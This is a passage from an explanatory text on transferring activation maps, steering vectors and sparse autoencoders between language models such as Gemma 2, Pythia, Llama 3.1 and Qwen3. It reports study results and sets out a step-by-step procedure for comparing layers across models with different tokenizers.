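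Matching layers by relative depth does not always pair the ones with the most similar activations. For a fixed layer of the small model, Chen and colleagues picked the layer of the large model with the highest SVCCA, a score for how strongly the main directions of two sets of activations correlate after linear transformations. The matched Gemma layers were at nearly the same relative depth, 0.77 and 0.79. But in Pythia, the layer halfway through the 6-layer model matched layer 4 of the 12-layer model, whereas relative depth would have selected layer 6.

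### Do steering vectors survive the transfer?

A map between streams can also transfer a steering vector from one model to another. Chen and colleagues took the difference between a Gemma model's average activations on a foreign language and on English, mapped it to the other Gemma model, and added the result to that model's activations. They measured success as the share of answers in the foreign language, over 163 prompts with no instruction to use it. Without steering, at most 1% of the 9B model's answers were in that language.

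| Target language | 9B model, its own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Dutch | 9% | 53% |

Averaged over all 20 languages, the transferred vectors succeeded about 22% of the time and the model's own vectors about 32%, but the results were sharply divided between languages. More common languages tended to transfer better, perhaps because the map's training text contained more of them.

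The 9B model's own vector is a poor upper limit for French and Dutch, where the transferred vector did far better. Chen and colleagues score each language by dividing the transferred vector's success by the own vector's success and capping the result at 1. French therefore counts as a perfect transfer, and the score doesn't show that the 9B model's own vector mostly failed.

They also used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each stream vector with a few active features from a large dictionary. The Gemma autoencoder left 21% of the variance unexplained in the 2B model and 42% after transfer to the 9B model. In the Pythia pair, however, starting further training from a transferred autoencoder reduced the computation needed to reach a high level of accuracy by 30–50%. In GPT-2, features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those related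 to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, also mapped steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, using layers at similar relative depth. On multiple-choice questions, they measured the difference between the logits of the two answers. The differences after steering with the transferred vector were highly correlated with those after steering with the 9B model's own vector. But on some questions the model strongly favours one answer even without steering, so the correlation could be high even if neither vector had much effect. Correlating the changes in logit difference caused by steering would avoid this problem.

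Their formula also adds the map's constant to the transferred vector. A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so the constant should cancel, as it does in Chen and colleagues' method. Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues reported mixed or negative results for affine maps.

### Models with different tokenizers

All these transfers are between models in the same family, which share a tokenizer. Bello and colleagues call transfer across tokenizers an open problem. If one model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another splits it into "unbel" and "ievable", the first model's "believ" has no matching token in the second.

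One solution is to compare only the last token of each word, because both models have read the same characters by then. Most tokenizers can return character positions, which make these tokens easy to find. This method keeps many vectors per passage but leaves out the states at earlier tokens in longer words.

Averaging all the tokens in a passage, as Gahtan and colleagues do within single models, avoids alignment. But the average loses the order of the tokens and is sensitive to the position-0 spike.

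The third option is to use only the final token of each passage, where both models have processed the whole text. This gives one vector per passage, so it needs many more passages. Near the end of the network, this vector also reflects the prediction of the next token, which may be a whole word in one vocabulary and a fragment in another. Late layers could seem less similar just because the vocabularies differ.

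These methods are enough for CKA or for testing a linear map, but not for ordinary stitching, because the receiving model's attention needs a vector at each of its own tokens, including those inside words.

### A worked comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B

The base versions of these models have 32 and 36 layers and use different tokenizers. Both apply RMSNorm before each sublayer and run attention before the MLP, so the attention and MLP contributions have the same role in each model.

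1. Choose 10,000 passages of mixed text and cut each one after the same number of words, not tokens. Set some aside for the final test. Record vectors at the last token of each word.
2. Leave out the first token. Llama's tokenizer adds a special start token and Qwen's does not, so dropping position 0 removes a marker from one model and real text from the other. Dropping the first few words from both measurements leaves the same words. The models still read them.
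3. Read the stream as it enters each layer, and each sublayer's output immediately before the addition. Take the stream after the last layer before the final normalisation.
4. Match by relative depth. Layer 8 of Llama corresponds to layer 9 of Qwen, and layer 16 to layer 18. Llama's layer 10 falls a quarter of the way between Qwen's layers 11 and 12, so interpolate between their values. Also compare whole quarters of the network, 8 layers against 9, because a single Qwen layer covers slightly less of the depth.
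5. For every word, calculate the relative norm and alignment of each sublayer and the growth factor of each layer. Report the median and the spread across words.
6. Repeat the measurements on both architectures with random weights. To check the match by relative depth, calculate debiased CKA for all 1,152 pairs of layers and compare the highest value with the maximum from shuffled passages.
7. Replace each layer's contribution with its average over many tokens, and measure how much the loss per character rises on the text set aside.

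Suppose the layers at half depth have a relative norm of 0.1 in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen, but replacing either layer raises the loss per character by the same amount. Qwen's layer then changes its stream more, but both layers matter equally to the prediction. If versions of the two models with random weights also differ by a factor of two, the architecture and initialisation alone could account for the difference in relative norm.
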